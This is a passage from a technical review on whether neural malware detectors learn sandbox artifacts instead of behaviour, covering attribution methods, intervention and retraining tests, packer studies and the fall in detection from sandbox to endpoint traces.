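One network detected PDF files that attack Adobe's Acrobat Reader. LIME highlighted a point where the program made the same indirect call several hundred times. The researchers traced this to the part of Acrobat Reader that handles TIFF images, which had a known vulnerability. The pattern occurred in all the malicious traces and none of the harmless ones. Harmless PDF files that the researchers made with TIFF images did not produce it either. LIME had found a real sign of the attack, but the researchers did not remove the pattern to check that the network needed it.

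The results were less clear for 13,394 malicious and 5,772 harmless Windows programs. When the image recorded only which API calls a program made, LIME highlighted calls for cryptography and web traffic in one malicious program. The network still reached 94% accuracy when the image recorded the order of the calls, but LIME then highlighted common calls such as GetProcAddress. The researchers considered this explanation ambiguous and suspected that the network had memorised at least one program.

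The explanation may still be accurate, because the network could have learned differences in how the programs were selected and run instead of malicious behaviour. The researchers kept only malware that ran for the full two minutes, and they describe simulated mouse clicks only for the harmless programs.

Warnecke and colleagues measured fidelity without experts by removing the features that each method ranked highest and recording how quickly the network's score fell. Integrated gradients and LRP did best on average, and SHAP did worst. LIME and SHAP often failed to explain why an app was harmless, because randomly removing features from a harmless app rarely made it look malicious. For more than 65% of the apps in one dataset, this happened too rarely to produce a meaningful explanation.

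The explanations were still useful for finding suspicious features. The PDF detector, for example, gave weight to the number of US letter-sized boxes in a document, which has little to do with security. Warnecke and colleagues found such features in all four datasets.

However, removal tests create unrealistic inputs. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a piece of vulnerable C code. Removing the 20% of words that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the network's score by 72%, but removing a random 20% lowered it by 88%. A large drop may therefore mean only that the input no longer looks like code. This makes Warnecke and colleagues' ranking of explanation methods less certain.

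In tests proposed by He and colleagues, the researcher knows what the network has learned. For one test, they add a small pattern, or trigger, to some inputs and gradually train the network to associate it with a class. A faithful method should highlight more of the trigger as the network comes to rely on it. In one image example, the correlation between highlighting and reliance was 0.98 for plain gradients and 0.61 for LIME. Integrated gradients also did well in these tests, which supports the earlier recommendation by Warnecke and colleagues.

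A trigger of this kind resembles an artifact, so the same test could help analysts choose an explanation method for traces. They would need to plant the artifact the way a sandbox does, with the same address in every related field, because a method that reliably finds a single planted token could still miss an address whose credit is spread over a hundred records.

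## Experiments that test whether a model depends on an artifact

An intervention test changes one part of the input or the training data and measures the effect on the model's output. It can settle questions that attribution leaves open. For example, if an analyst changes only a library's address in a trace and the model's verdict changes, the new address must have caused the change, regardless of the attribution scores.

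The analyst still has to decide what to change, and explanations are not always a reliable way to choose. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built models that relied on planted artifacts. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective at detecting this reliance when the user did not know what the artifact was. Feature attribution could also point to artifacts that a model did not use.

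Another way to find suspects is to search the data before training anything. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, did this for classifiers of encrypted network traffic, which can learn to recognise internet addresses or timestamps instead of the kind of traffic. They rank every field X by its adjusted mutual information with the label Y:

AMI = ( I(X; Y) − E[I] ) / ( max(H(X), H(Y)) − E[I] )

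I(X; Y) is the information the field gives about the label, E[I] is the amount it would seem to give by chance with shuffled labels, and H measures how much a variable varies. A score of 1 means the field and the label determine each other, and a score of 0 means the field gives no more information about the label than expected by chance. In the earlier example of 2,000 traces, where all the malware and 50 harmless programs contain the address A, the presence of A scores about 0.85.

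A real sign of malware can score as high as an artifact, so a person has to judge which of the top fields are plausible. The ranking also scores each field separately, so it can miss an address that occurs equally often in both classes but identifies the machine that ran the malware when combined with the Windows version.

The tests below come in order of how directly they show what an already trained network relies on.

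### Replacing the values of one field

An analyst could swap the library addresses between the two classes' sandboxes, a test missing from Qu and colleagues' study. Every copy of an address has to change together. If ADVAPI32.dll moves from 0x76520000 to 0x74A00000, CryptDeriveKey has to move from 0x76563464 to 0x74A43464, or the trace becomes impossible. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues randomise the sequence numbers that order a connection's packets, they choose a random number for the first packet but keep the differences between the numbers, which reflect packet length.

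Any change to a trace may disturb a network a little, so the test needs a control change of the same size. Here the control replaces the same addresses with those from another machine in the same sandbox. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Addresses in the trace | Malware flagged (of 1,000) | Harmless programs flagged (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 950 | 10 |
| From another machine in the same sandbox (control) | 940 | 12 |
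| From a machine that was not in the training data | 800 | 15 |
| From the other class's sandbox | 610 | 380 |

The network detects only 10 fewer programs in the control, but 340 fewer when the addresses come from the other class's sandbox. The difference, 330 of 1,000 programs, is the effect of what the network has learned about these particular addresses. It still detects 610 programs with the other class's addresses, so it must also use something else, which could be behaviour or another artifact.

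The last column helps to rule out that the change merely damaged the traces. Damage rarely makes a harmless program look malicious, as Warnecke and colleagues found with Android apps. False alarms rose from 12 to 380, which is hard to explain unless the network treats the addresses as a sign of malware.

A positive result shows that this network's verdicts depend on these values, but not that the values are spurious, because replacing CryptDeriveKey with another function's name might also change the verdict. Deciding whether the values are spurious requires knowing what the field means.

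A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because a model may still depend on an artifact when changing it alone has no effect. For example, a detector might flag a program if it finds either the malware sandbox's address or its user name. Replacing only one changes nothing because the other still triggers the detector. The dependence shows up only when both are replaced, so analysts should also change suspected artifacts in combination.

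These experiments should compare raw scores as well as verdicts. Many networks compute a raw score and then convert it to a final score between 0 and 1. A raw score of 9.2 becomes 0.9999 and one of 4.6 becomes 0.99, so removing an artifact can halve the raw score while barely changing the final score.

There seems to be no published test of this kind for the addresses in sandbox traces.

### Repeated runs and unfamiliar machines

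Recording the same program again changes all the run-specific values at once, and the new trace is certain to be realistic. But if the sandbox restores the same snapshot, most addresses will stay the same, so the second run has to follow a fresh boot.

Malware can also behave differently from one run to the next, for instance because its control server has gone offline. Another run from the original snapshot shows how much the verdicts vary for such reasons. If 20 of 1,000 verdicts change between two runs from that snapshot and 300 change after a reboot (again invented numbers), the network probably depends on something the reboot changed. The traces from before and after the reboot don't show which value it was, but they supply realistic values for the replacement test. If the verdicts stay the same after the reboot, the network may still rely on the user name, the disk name or missing log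 entries, which a reboot doesn't change.

Researchers can also test for artifacts by leaving every trace from one machine or sandbox out of the training data and using those traces only for testing. A drop in accuracy, like the one Jindal and colleagues found with Cuckoo reports, shows that where the traces were recorded matters, but the cause could be the names in the log or a real difference in how programs behave there. Training a second network with some traces from the held-out machine helps separate these causes. If that network does well there, malware is not simply harder to recognise on that machine.

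A network that does equally well on a machine left out of training has not relied on anything peculiar to the training machines. It may still rely on something all the machines share, so leaving out one of the 12 virtual machines in Prague would not reveal an artifact of the whole installation. Testing in a sandbox also cannot replace testing on users' own computers.

The best controlled experiment of this type held out packers instead of machines. A packer compresses or encrypts a program file and adds a short routine that restores the program in memory when it starts. Malware authors use packers to hide their code from static analysis, and software companies use them to protect theirs from copying. For *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (2020), Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues packed a large collection of malicious and harmless programs with widely used packers, then trained random forests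 on static features. Error rates were fairly low when the training data included all the packers. When they left one packer out and tested on programs packed with it, the false alarm rate was 44% for tElock, 47% for PECompact and 83% for kkrunchy. The forests had evidently learned patterns that depended on the packer.

### Removing a field and retraining

Deleting a field from a trained network's input can give misleading results, because the network was never trained on inputs without that field. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect in image classification. A network's accuracy fell from 76.7% on ordinary photographs to 0.5% when the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the drop came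 from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information.

For traces, researchers would remove the addresses from all training and test data and retrain the network several times, because results vary a little between runs. If accuracy falls, the addresses held information that the new network could not find elsewhere. Hooker and colleagues think it very likely in such a case that the original network used that information too. The fall alone doesn't show that the information is spurious, but a fall on test data recorded like the training data, together with a rise on data recorded differently, suggests that it is. *Nebula*'s filters had this effect.

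If accuracy stays the same, the new network did not need the addresses, but the original may still have relied on them completely. Suppose that in the 2,000 traces the sandbox's user name occurs in exactly the same programs as the address A. The original network could then reach 97.5% using only the address, and the new one could reach 97.5% using only the user name. Hooker and colleagues confirmed with artificial data that accuracy may not fall until the last of several redundant features is removed. Only a test on the original network, such as replacing the addresses in its input, can show what that network used.

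Remove-and-retrain was designed to compare explanation methods by removing whatever each one ranks highest and then retraining the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that these comparisons have a persistent bias related to how blurry an explanation is. This bias should matter less when the field to remove is chosen in advance.

*Malware Through the Lens of Computer Vision* (Cardeira, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, shows how easy it is to misread both kinds of removal. Cardeira trained networks to sort pictures made from program files into 14 groups, 12 of malware and two of harmless programs. In one type of picture, brightness shows how random the bytes are. The network was 99.8% accurate on pictures of this type made from files compressed with ZIP. Blacking out the top four of 224 rows reduced its accuracy to 7%, no better than guessing,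 and blacking out the bottom 32 rows reduced it to 13%.

Cardeira suspected that the network was reacting to the black rows themselves, because pictures of compressed files are bright almost everywhere. If so, the blackout results did not show that it needed each edge of the picture. To check, he cropped the bottom ten rows, which contained the padding, and retrained the network. Accuracy was again 99.8%. He concludes that the network does not use the padding, but the result shows only that a network can be trained to do without it. He also left the top rows in place, where blacking out had the largest effect.

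Whether a field is replaceable can also depend on the model. Wang and colleagues altered suspicious fields in six network traffic datasets, apparently in both the training and the test data. In one dataset of app traffic sent through a VPN, randomising the sequence numbers lowered a neural network's accuracy from 96.2% to 85.3%, but a decision tree's only from 96.6% to 95.5%. Altering internet addresses and ports lowered both models' accuracy in every dataset. Wang and colleagues write that altering server names did too, but accuracy rose in several of their comparisons.

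### Linking an artifact to the label on purpose

Researchers can also create the artifact themselves. They might record the same programs twice, once with all the malware on one snapshot and all the harmless programs on another, and once with both classes spread evenly over the two. If a network trained on the first set depends on the snapshot and one trained on the second does not, the link between snapshot and class caused the dependence. This experiment gives the strongest evidence about how networks come to learn an artifact, but weaker evidence about any network trained earlier on other data.

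Aghakhani and colleagues packed the harmless training programs with one group of packers and the malicious ones with another. The resulting classifier labelled anything packed by the first group harmless and anything packed by the second malicious, regardless of what the program did.

The researchers also checked for leftover clues. They wrote a packer that encrypts the entire program, so that nothing in the file reveals its behaviour, and applied it to both malware and harmless programs. A classifier trained and tested on these files could not tell the two apart, as expected when no information remains. If it had succeeded, the files would have contained a clue that the researchers had overlooked.

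A very clear demonstration comes from Android apps. Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*, noticed that researchers often combine old malware with recent harmless apps, because malware collections are rarely updated. They took apps from 2010 to 2020 and varied the dates of the two classes. The table gives the results for Drebin, a detector that uses a linear model to classify apps by static features such as permissions and API calls:

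| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes from 2010–2020 | Same periods | 92.4% |
| Malware from 2010–2012, harmless apps from 2018–2020 | Same periods | 99.3% |
| Malware from 2010–2012, harmless apps from 2018–2020 | Periods swapped | 14% |
| Malware from 2018–2020, harmless apps from 2010–2012 | Same periods | 99.1% |
| Malware from 2018–2020, harmless apps from 2010–2012 | Periods swapped | 9% |

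Both classes were the same size, so a detector that had learned nothing would score about 50%. A score of 14% or 9% means Drebin was using a cue that now indicated the wrong class. This makes swapping more informative than removing the link, since a drop to 50% could also mean the test apps were hard to classify.

Drebin's weights show that the cue was the app's age. An advertising component that Google added in 2013 counted as a sign of whichever class, harmless or malicious, had the newer apps. A call that retrieves the phone's identification number counted strongly towards malware when the malware was old. Google discouraged use of the call from 2017, and its weight was close to zero when the malware was recent. An analyst would readily accept this call as evidence of spying, and a single explanation would not reveal that it mainly indicated the app's age.

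### Packed files and the string "QQSV"

*Beyond the Wrapper* varied how strongly packing was associated with the label across six experiments. Each used 4,396 malicious files, all packed, and as many harmless ones. The share of harmless files that were packed rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. The files came from the collection by Aghakhani and colleagues, and the classifier was TabNet, a neural network for tables of features.

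The researchers used a tool called TRUSTEE to find out what TabNet had learned. TRUSTEE builds a surrogate decision tree, which classifies a file by a series of simple tests, such as whether it contains a certain string. The tree is trained to reproduce the network's classifications instead of the true labels. If it does so accurately, its tests suggest what distinguishes the files that the network flags. The researchers repeated each experiment five times with different samples, then examined the most important features in the files themselves.

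With no packed harmless files, the string "QQSV" came first in four of the five runs. It is not a word. The bytes for these letters are also four machine instructions, which save the contents of three registers (small storage locations in the processor):

```
Q = 51    push ecx
Q = 51    push ecx
S = 53    push ebx
V = 56    push esi
```

The researchers traced the sequence to Microsoft's compiler. In the first run, it occurred in 3,018 of the harmless files but only 339 of the malicious ones, because packing hides a program's original instructions. The rule "QQSV means harmless" alone would therefore have correctly classified about 80% of the files.

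Once a fifth of the harmless files were packed, the most important features became mostly byte sequences from the certificates that software companies use to sign their programs. These stayed important even when every file was packed. Breaking the link between packing and the label removed one shortcut, but the network still did not rely mainly on program code.

The study counts certificates among the artifacts. Unlike "QQSV", however, a certificate may also help distinguish harmless programs from malware on customers' computers, if companies sign their programs more often than attackers sign malware. In that case, a certificate is not spurious in the formal sense, although a detector that relies on it will misjudge unsigned harmless programs.

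The evidence that TabNet used these features is indirect, since it comes from a tree that imitates the network. The researchers could have tested this directly by changing the entry for "QQSV" from present to absent and running TabNet again. They repeated the experiments with XGBoost and concluded that the dependence is not specific to one model. But for the mix without packed harmless files, the reported importances for XGBoost and TabNet agree to three decimal places in all five runs. Two separately trained models are very unlikely to match this closely, so one set of numbers was probably copied from the other by mistake.

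Another experiment, on the EMBER collection, shows how a surrogate can oversimplify. In one run, the surrogate tree gave all the importance to whether a program imports GetDC, a common graphics function. A tree that uses only this feature is unlikely to reproduce the verdicts of a classifier with over 95% accuracy.

### Empty regions and the size of a file

Perasso and colleagues measured how much attribution falls on parts of a file that should not matter. They applied integrated gradients to two networks that take a file's raw bytes, using 210 malicious files and 210 harmless ones from Windows 11. The meaningless parts were an old header kept for compatibility with DOS, the empty space between sections, and any data after the last section. For each region, they computed

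share = (sum of squared attributions in the region) / (sum of squared attributions in the file)

| Network | Files | DOS header | Empty space | Program code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | harmless | 4.9% | 25.7% | 53.9% |
| MalConv | malicious | 7.1% | 9.1% | 51.1% |
| BBDNN | harmless | 2.3% | 40.8% | 48.0% |
| BBDNN | malicious | 2.7% | 11.2% | 55.3% |

Program code received the largest share, but empty space received up to two fifths in harmless files. Data after the last section always received 0%. This may be because MalConv takes only the first megabyte of a file and BBDNN the first 100 kilobytes, so their input often leaves out the end of the file.

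These shares are not percentages of the network's decision, because squaring favours attribution concentrated on a few bytes. If one byte has an attribution of 0.3 and 30 others have 0.01 each, both groups total 0.3, but the single byte gets a 97% share. Perasso and colleagues also did not change the empty space to see whether the verdict changed. The space is well suited to such a test, because overwriting it normally leaves the program's behaviour intact.

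Another Delft bachelor's student, de Jonge (2026), did follow attribution with an intervention in *An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications*. He trained a network on images of files, in which each pixel's brightness is the value of a byte, and ranked the files' sections using LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, a gradient method for convolutional networks. Blacking out the top section from SHAP for each family reduced accuracy from 99.9% to 63%. Blacking out the top three sections from any of the methods reduced it to below 50%.

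One highly ranked section of the Windows files was .eh_frame, which stores information for handling errors. The compiler generates it, so de Jonge suspects that the network partly recognises the tools used to build the malware. This is plausible, but his experiment does not isolate that section. Blacking out three random sections also lowered accuracy, to about 72%, and these were not matched in size to the sections they were compared with. Because he did not retrain the network, some of the drop in accuracy may come from the black areas themselves.

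Cardeira evidently used the same collection and tested simple baselines on it. A random forest given only each file's size put 100% of the unpacked files in the right group. A heatmap of sections could not reveal that a network relied on size, because size is a property of the whole file and affects the layout of the entire picture, leaving no single section to highlight or black out. Every unpacked file also had a near-duplicate in another part of the data, so a network could succeed by recognising files it had almost memorised.

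A baseline of this kind takes minutes and shows which shortcuts are available, but not whether a network uses them. Cardeira was able to test this on files packed with MPRESS, most of which were similar in size and none of which had near-duplicates. On these files, size alone gave 52.5% and size combined with a few measures of randomness gave 86.5%, but his best network reached 99.6%. The network must have used something more, though not necessarily the malicious code. The collection is also synthetic, which may make all of these shortcuts stronger than they are in real malware.

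For sandbox traces, equivalent baselines would be one classifier that receives only the length of the trace and another that receives only its addresses. If either scores about as well as the full network, the full network's score is poor evidence that it has learned behaviour.

### Examining the inside of a network

These tests treat the network as a closed box, but researchers can also study its activations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to a score. An early study, *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification* (Coull and Gardner, 2019), examined networks trained on up to 15.6 million Windows files. It identified the bytes that most strongly activated each of the 96 filters in the first layer. Many filters responded to the names of imported functions or to common instruction sequences. In one network, the most active filter responded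 only to padding between sections. However, a strong activation does not show how much a filter contributes to the verdict.

Newer methods include probing, activation patching and sparse autoencoders. Researchers have applied them to related tasks, but no published work seems to use any of them on a network trained to detect malware from sandbox traces.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (2025) describes probing as a common way to show that a feature is present in a network. For a malware detector, researchers could train a probe to predict which snapshot a trace came from. Success would show that the network's activations contain this information, though the network might not use it. If the probe failed at every layer, the network would probably have discarded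 the information.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses a piece of information, as well as whether that information is present. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the network on a normal input and on an altered one that leads to a wrong answer, then copies an activation from the first run into the second. If this restores the right answer, the activation carries information that the right answer depends on. The replacement test on addresses provides suitable pairs of traces. In an invented example, a malware trace has a raw score of 3.0, which falls to −1.0 after the address swap. Copying one layer's activations for the function lookups raises the score to 2.2, which restores 3.2 of the lost 4.0 points, or 80%. Most of the address's effect must then pass through those activations.

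Patching one place at a time, like changing one field at a time, can obscure interactions. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (November 2026) tested pairs of places in three language models. In 171 of 185 runs, the predicted interaction was over ten times more visible when the researchers patched both places together.

The closest work on malware concerns language models that classify source code. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, gave three such models 1,500 malicious and 1,500 harmless Python packages and looked for the neurons that influenced their answers. Amplifying the neurons that helped detection and suppressing those that hindered it could raise accuracy, while doing the opposite pushed the answers towards a single class. The size and consistency of these effects depended heavily on the model. The experiment shows that the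 neurons influence the answer, but not whether they respond to malicious behaviour or to something else that the malicious packages have in common. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) describes similar interventions on models that detect security flaws in code, such as switching off the 20 neurons that respond most selectively to flawed code.

Probing and patching require a suspect, whereas a sparse autoencoder might find one. It is a second network that converts a row of activations x into a much longer row h, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to reconstruct x from it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form:

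h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The function σ is often ReLU. Training adjusts the weights W and b to reduce the loss. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises many active entries in h. Each entry of h then tends to respond to one recognisable concept, whereas a single neuron may respond to several unrelated ones.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that shows which texts activate each sparse autoencoder entry and which mistakes the classifier makes on those texts. Applied to traces, such a tool might reveal an entry that is active only for one virtual machine, even if nobody had thought to look for differences between machines. The analyst could then set that entry to zero and measure how many verdicts change.

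It is uncertain how well this method would work on malware detectors. Breuer, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explaining Classification Models in Security with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it as underexplored in security, where networks are usually smaller than the language models it was developed on. They obtained meaningful concepts from detectors of hate speech and deepfakes, but also found problems that they think must be solved before the method is useful in security.

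## What spurious features cost on real computers

An intervention test can show that a network relies on an artifact, but not how much malware it will miss as a result. Measuring that requires traces from endpoints, the computers people use, and normally only antivirus companies have these traces. Kaya and colleagues obtained a large collection from one such company and tested three existing kinds of detector on it. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate fell from about 95% on sandbox traces to 17% on endpoint traces, and spurious features explain only part of the fall.

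### Traces from sandboxes and endpoints

The company's product recorded about a million traces on Windows computers in over 100 countries between January and July 2018. The traces came from about 26,000 programs, of which 900 were malicious. Static checks had failed to classify these programs, so the product let them run and logged their actions while people used their computers as usual, and the malicious ones caused real infections.

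For comparison, Kaya and colleagues downloaded reports on about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 harmless programs from two commercial sandboxes, Tencent HABO and VirusTotal. They did not rerun the programs, because old malware often stops working once its control servers are gone.

Their common format for the traces keeps only a few kinds of action: creating files, processes and mutexes, creating or deleting registry keys, and injecting code into other processes. They also normalised hashes and similar values. The format leaves out function lookups, so library addresses such as 0x76520000 are very unlikely to have contributed to the results.

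One of the three detectors has the design of Neurlux and another that of *Nebula*. The third, which follows an earlier system called MalDy, is the simplest. It counts pairs of neighbouring words in the trace, such as two adjacent parts of a file path, and a neural network classifies the counts. All three trained on programs from before April 2018 and were then tested on later ones:

| Training traces | Test traces | Word pairs | Neurlux design | *Nebula* design |
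|---|---|---|---|---|
| HABO | HABO | 95.0% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| HABO | VirusTotal | 70.4% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| HABO | Endpoints | 16.7% | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| VirusTotal | Endpoints | 17.3% | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Endpoints | Endpoints | 49.5% | 43.5% | 42.8% |

Training on both sandboxes together barely helped, with at most 17.5% on endpoints.

Even these figures are optimistic, because each is the average of the 20 versions of a network that did best on the relevant test set, and a developer without endpoint traces could not have picked those versions. When Kaya and colleagues picked the versions that did best on HABO traces, the word-pair network caught only 11.2% of endpoint malware. The ranking of its versions on HABO had almost no correlation (0.03) with their ranking on endpoints, while their ranking on the unfamiliar VirusTotal sandbox had a correlation of 0.45. Kaya and colleagues therefore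 recommend choosing between versions on a sandbox that supplied no training data, although this worked less well for the Neurlux design.

Suppose static checks stop 9,500 of 10,000 malicious programs. If the behavioural detector catches 95% of the remaining 500, it misses 25. If its detection rate falls to 49%, it misses 255, and at 17% it misses 415. The detectors in this study also receive the complete trace, so they can identify malware only after it has finished running.

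### Harder programs

Part of the fall comes from the mix of programs, not from how a sandbox records them. Static checks come first, so the behavioural detector gets mostly difficult programs. Generic malware, which antivirus products flag without being able to name a family, made up 23.8% of the malware in the endpoint test set but only 4.8% in the sandbox test set. Borderline programs, those flagged by 1 to 19 of the products on VirusTotal, made up 27.7% of all programs in the endpoint test set and 15.9% in the sandbox test set. Researchers often leave borderline programs out of their test data.

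Kaya and colleagues measured the effect by changing which programs were in the test set. The table gives detection rates for the word-pair network, using the versions that did best on endpoints:

| Programs in the test set | HABO to HABO | HABO to endpoints | Endpoints to endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.2% | 16.7% | 49.5% |
| Only generic malware | 38.4% | 9.8% | 23.9% |
| No generic malware | 95.6% | 18.6% | 56.8% |
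| No borderline programs | 96.7% | 22.6% | 66.9% |
| Malware families in the same proportions as on endpoints | 63.2% | 16.7% | 49.5% |

In the last row, the first column still uses HABO traces, but the mix of malware families matches the mix on the endpoints. Changing the mix alone lowers detection by 30 points, from 93.2% to 63.2%. Switching to endpoint traces lowers it by another 46.5 points.

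The recording accounts for only part of those 46.5 points, because the experiment matched only the malware, and the harmless programs on endpoints are also harder to classify. Microsoft published 7.8% of the harmless programs in the endpoint test set, more than any other publisher, and nearly all of these were updates for Windows Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. These updates make sensitive changes to the system, and even the network trained on endpoints gave them an average score of 37%, about two and a half times the average for harmless programs. The sandbox test set contained only two such updates.

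A few harmless programs with high scores can make a classifier miss much more malware at a fixed false alarm rate. The endpoint test set has about 8,100 harmless programs, so a rate of 1% permits 81 false alarms. Roughly 620 of these programs are Defender updates. If many of them score high, the operator has to raise the threshold to stay within the limit, and the classifier misses the malware that scores below it.

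Comparing the two networks on endpoint traces avoids this problem, since both face the same programs. The one trained on endpoint traces detected 33 percentage points more of the malware than the one trained on HABO, even though it learned from only about 500 malicious programs, compared with 46,400 for HABO. The gap might be wider with training sets of equal size. In a separate experiment, detection was 35% with a quarter of the endpoint training data, 41% with half and 46% with all of it. Kaya and colleagues doubt that more data would raise detection to the level of the sandbox tests.

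### Wrong labels

Kaya and colleagues labelled a program as malware if more than five antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it. This rule makes mistakes on borderline programs. The endpoint training data contained 19 programs from the game platform Roblox, six of which were labelled malware. None of the 29 Roblox programs in the test data were. The network trained on endpoint data gave those 29 an average score of 40%, so it had apparently learned from a few wrong labels to associate a harmless publisher with malware.

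Kaya and colleagues compared the labels they had used for training on endpoint data with recent ones. They found that 97% agreed and concluded that label noise had little effect. However, the other 3% of some 17,000 programs is about 500, roughly the number of malicious programs in that training set. If many of the wrong labels were on harmless programs, as with Roblox, they could have affected training considerably.

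A correct label for a program can also be misleading for one of its traces. HABO's traces of the ransomware WannaCry contained none of the known signs of its activity in 10.1% of cases. Researchers still label these traces malicious, so the network may learn to associate their other contents with malware.

### Variation between machines

The same program can leave very different traces on different computers. Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, measured this using 7.6 million traces from 5.4 million computers, the source of the endpoint traces above. For each program, they computed the interquartile range of the number of actions per trace, which is the width of the range covering the middle half of the traces. The median of these ranges was 59 actions for malware, 19 for unwanted programs such as aggressive adware, and 8 for harmless programs.

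The worm Ramnit can behave differently in a sandbox than on a user's computer. On a vulnerable version of Windows 7, if it lacks administrator rights, it exploits a flaw in the system to obtain them and creates dozens of mutexes in the process. It skips this step if it already has administrator rights or is running on another version of Windows. Many sandboxes run Windows 7, so a network trained on sandbox data could learn to recognise Ramnit by mutexes that it never creates on many users' computers.

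The values in the traces varied even more. Avllazagaj and colleagues typically found no complete value, such as a full file path, that a program used on every machine, except for file extensions. This was also true of harmless programs, though they tended to reuse the same values when they ran again on the same machine. Parts of values were more stable. On average, the file names from one trace of a malicious program were enough to recognise 82% of its other traces, and adding traces from two more machines brought most of the possible improvement.

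Sandboxes hide much of this variation. Kaya and colleagues measured how different traces are by compressing them together. If two traces have a lot in common, the compressed pair is hardly larger than one of them alone, and the distance is close to 0. If they share almost nothing, it is close to 1. These are average distances between traces of related programs:

| Programs | Within HABO | Within VirusTotal | HABO to VirusTotal | Between endpoints | HABO to endpoints |
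|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Emotet | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Khalesi (steals data) | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Opera (browser) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Roblox | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

WannaCry's HABO traces differ from its endpoint traces much more than the endpoint traces differ from each other, so the sandbox itself has a large effect. Opera's HABO traces differ from its endpoint traces no more than the endpoint traces differ from each other. The main problem with Opera is that the sandbox recorded almost the same trace every time, while real use varies. Roblox's launcher, for instance, waits for someone to click. On endpoints it either downloaded a long list of game files or started the game, but it never started the game in either sandbox.

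The network's scores fall as these distances grow. When trained on HABO, it gave Emotet traces from endpoints a score of about 90% if their average distance from HABO's Emotet traces was 0.60, but only 60% if it was 0.75.

Transfer from endpoints to sandboxes also fails. On the public leaderboard that Kaya and colleagues maintain, the basic network trained on endpoints caught 49.5% of endpoint malware but only 9.0% of the malware in HABO and 20.9% in VirusTotal. Learned sandbox artifacts cannot explain the drop, because the network had never trained on sandbox traces. Differences in the programs and in the environment may both have contributed.

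### The sandbox's own programs

Some of what the sandbox networks could learn was clearly spurious. Kaya and colleagues found over 100 names that were common in one sandbox's malware traces but rare or absent elsewhere. These are four of them:

| Name in the trace | Sandbox | Share of programs there | Of these, malware | Share of programs on endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SogouExplorer, a Chinese browser | HABO | 9.0% | 100% | 0.2% |
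| PersonalBankPortal, a Chinese bank's software | HABO | 3.3% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Spotify | VirusTotal | 3.0% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Python | VirusTotal | 3.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

No endpoint program whose trace contained SogouExplorer, Spotify or Python was malware. The sandbox operators had probably installed SogouExplorer, Spotify and Python to make their machines look real, and the bank's software to tempt malware into attacking it. Viruses that attach themselves to other programs then infected whatever they found.

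A detector should learn to recognise code being attached to someone else's program, because that behaviour is harmful. The program's name is an artifact, but a network can learn it more easily because it is always the same word. Normalising addresses and hashes would not remove it. These names were available as shortcuts in training, but Kaya and colleagues did not replace "Spotify" with another program's name and measure the change in detection, so it is unknown how much of the fall the names caused.

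### Why a short trace looks malicious

When malware detects a sandbox and quits at once, its nearly empty trace is still labelled "malware", so a classifier can learn to treat short traces as a sign of malware.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 malicious programs detect the sandbox and quit within ten actions, and that 30 of 1,000 harmless programs also finish that quickly. About 91% of the short traces are then malicious, so a classifier can learn to treat a short trace as a sign of malware. On an endpoint, the 300 malicious programs detect no sandbox and keep running, which makes their traces longer, while the 30 harmless programs still finish quickly. The learned rule then raises the scores of those harmless programs and misses the 300 malicious ones.

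The word-pair network can learn this rule without being given the trace length separately, because a short trace leaves nearly all of the network's 16,384 counts at zero. Kaya and colleagues found that a network trained on HABO gave the shortest traces higher scores in both the sandbox and the endpoint tests. Very short traces were much more likely to be malware in HABO, but not on endpoints. About 20% of endpoint traces had fewer than ten actions, and on these the network caught 15% of the malware, compared with 20% on all traces.

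They also compared 30 malware families that occurred in both test sets. Nine had shorter traces in HABO than on endpoints, which suggests that they were evading the sandbox:

| Families | Caught in HABO | Caught on endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 9 that probably evade the sandbox | 89.8% | 20.4% |
| 21 that probably do not | 83.0% | 23.3% |

The sandbox figures, from about 2,900 programs in each group, fit the explanation well. Malware that hides its behaviour should be harder to detect, unless the classifier is detecting the hiding itself. The endpoint figures are weak evidence, because the nine families had only 49 programs there and catching one or two more would have closed the gap. Training on traces cut to the same length, or without the malware that quit early, would test the explanation directly.

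### Matching the training data to the endpoints

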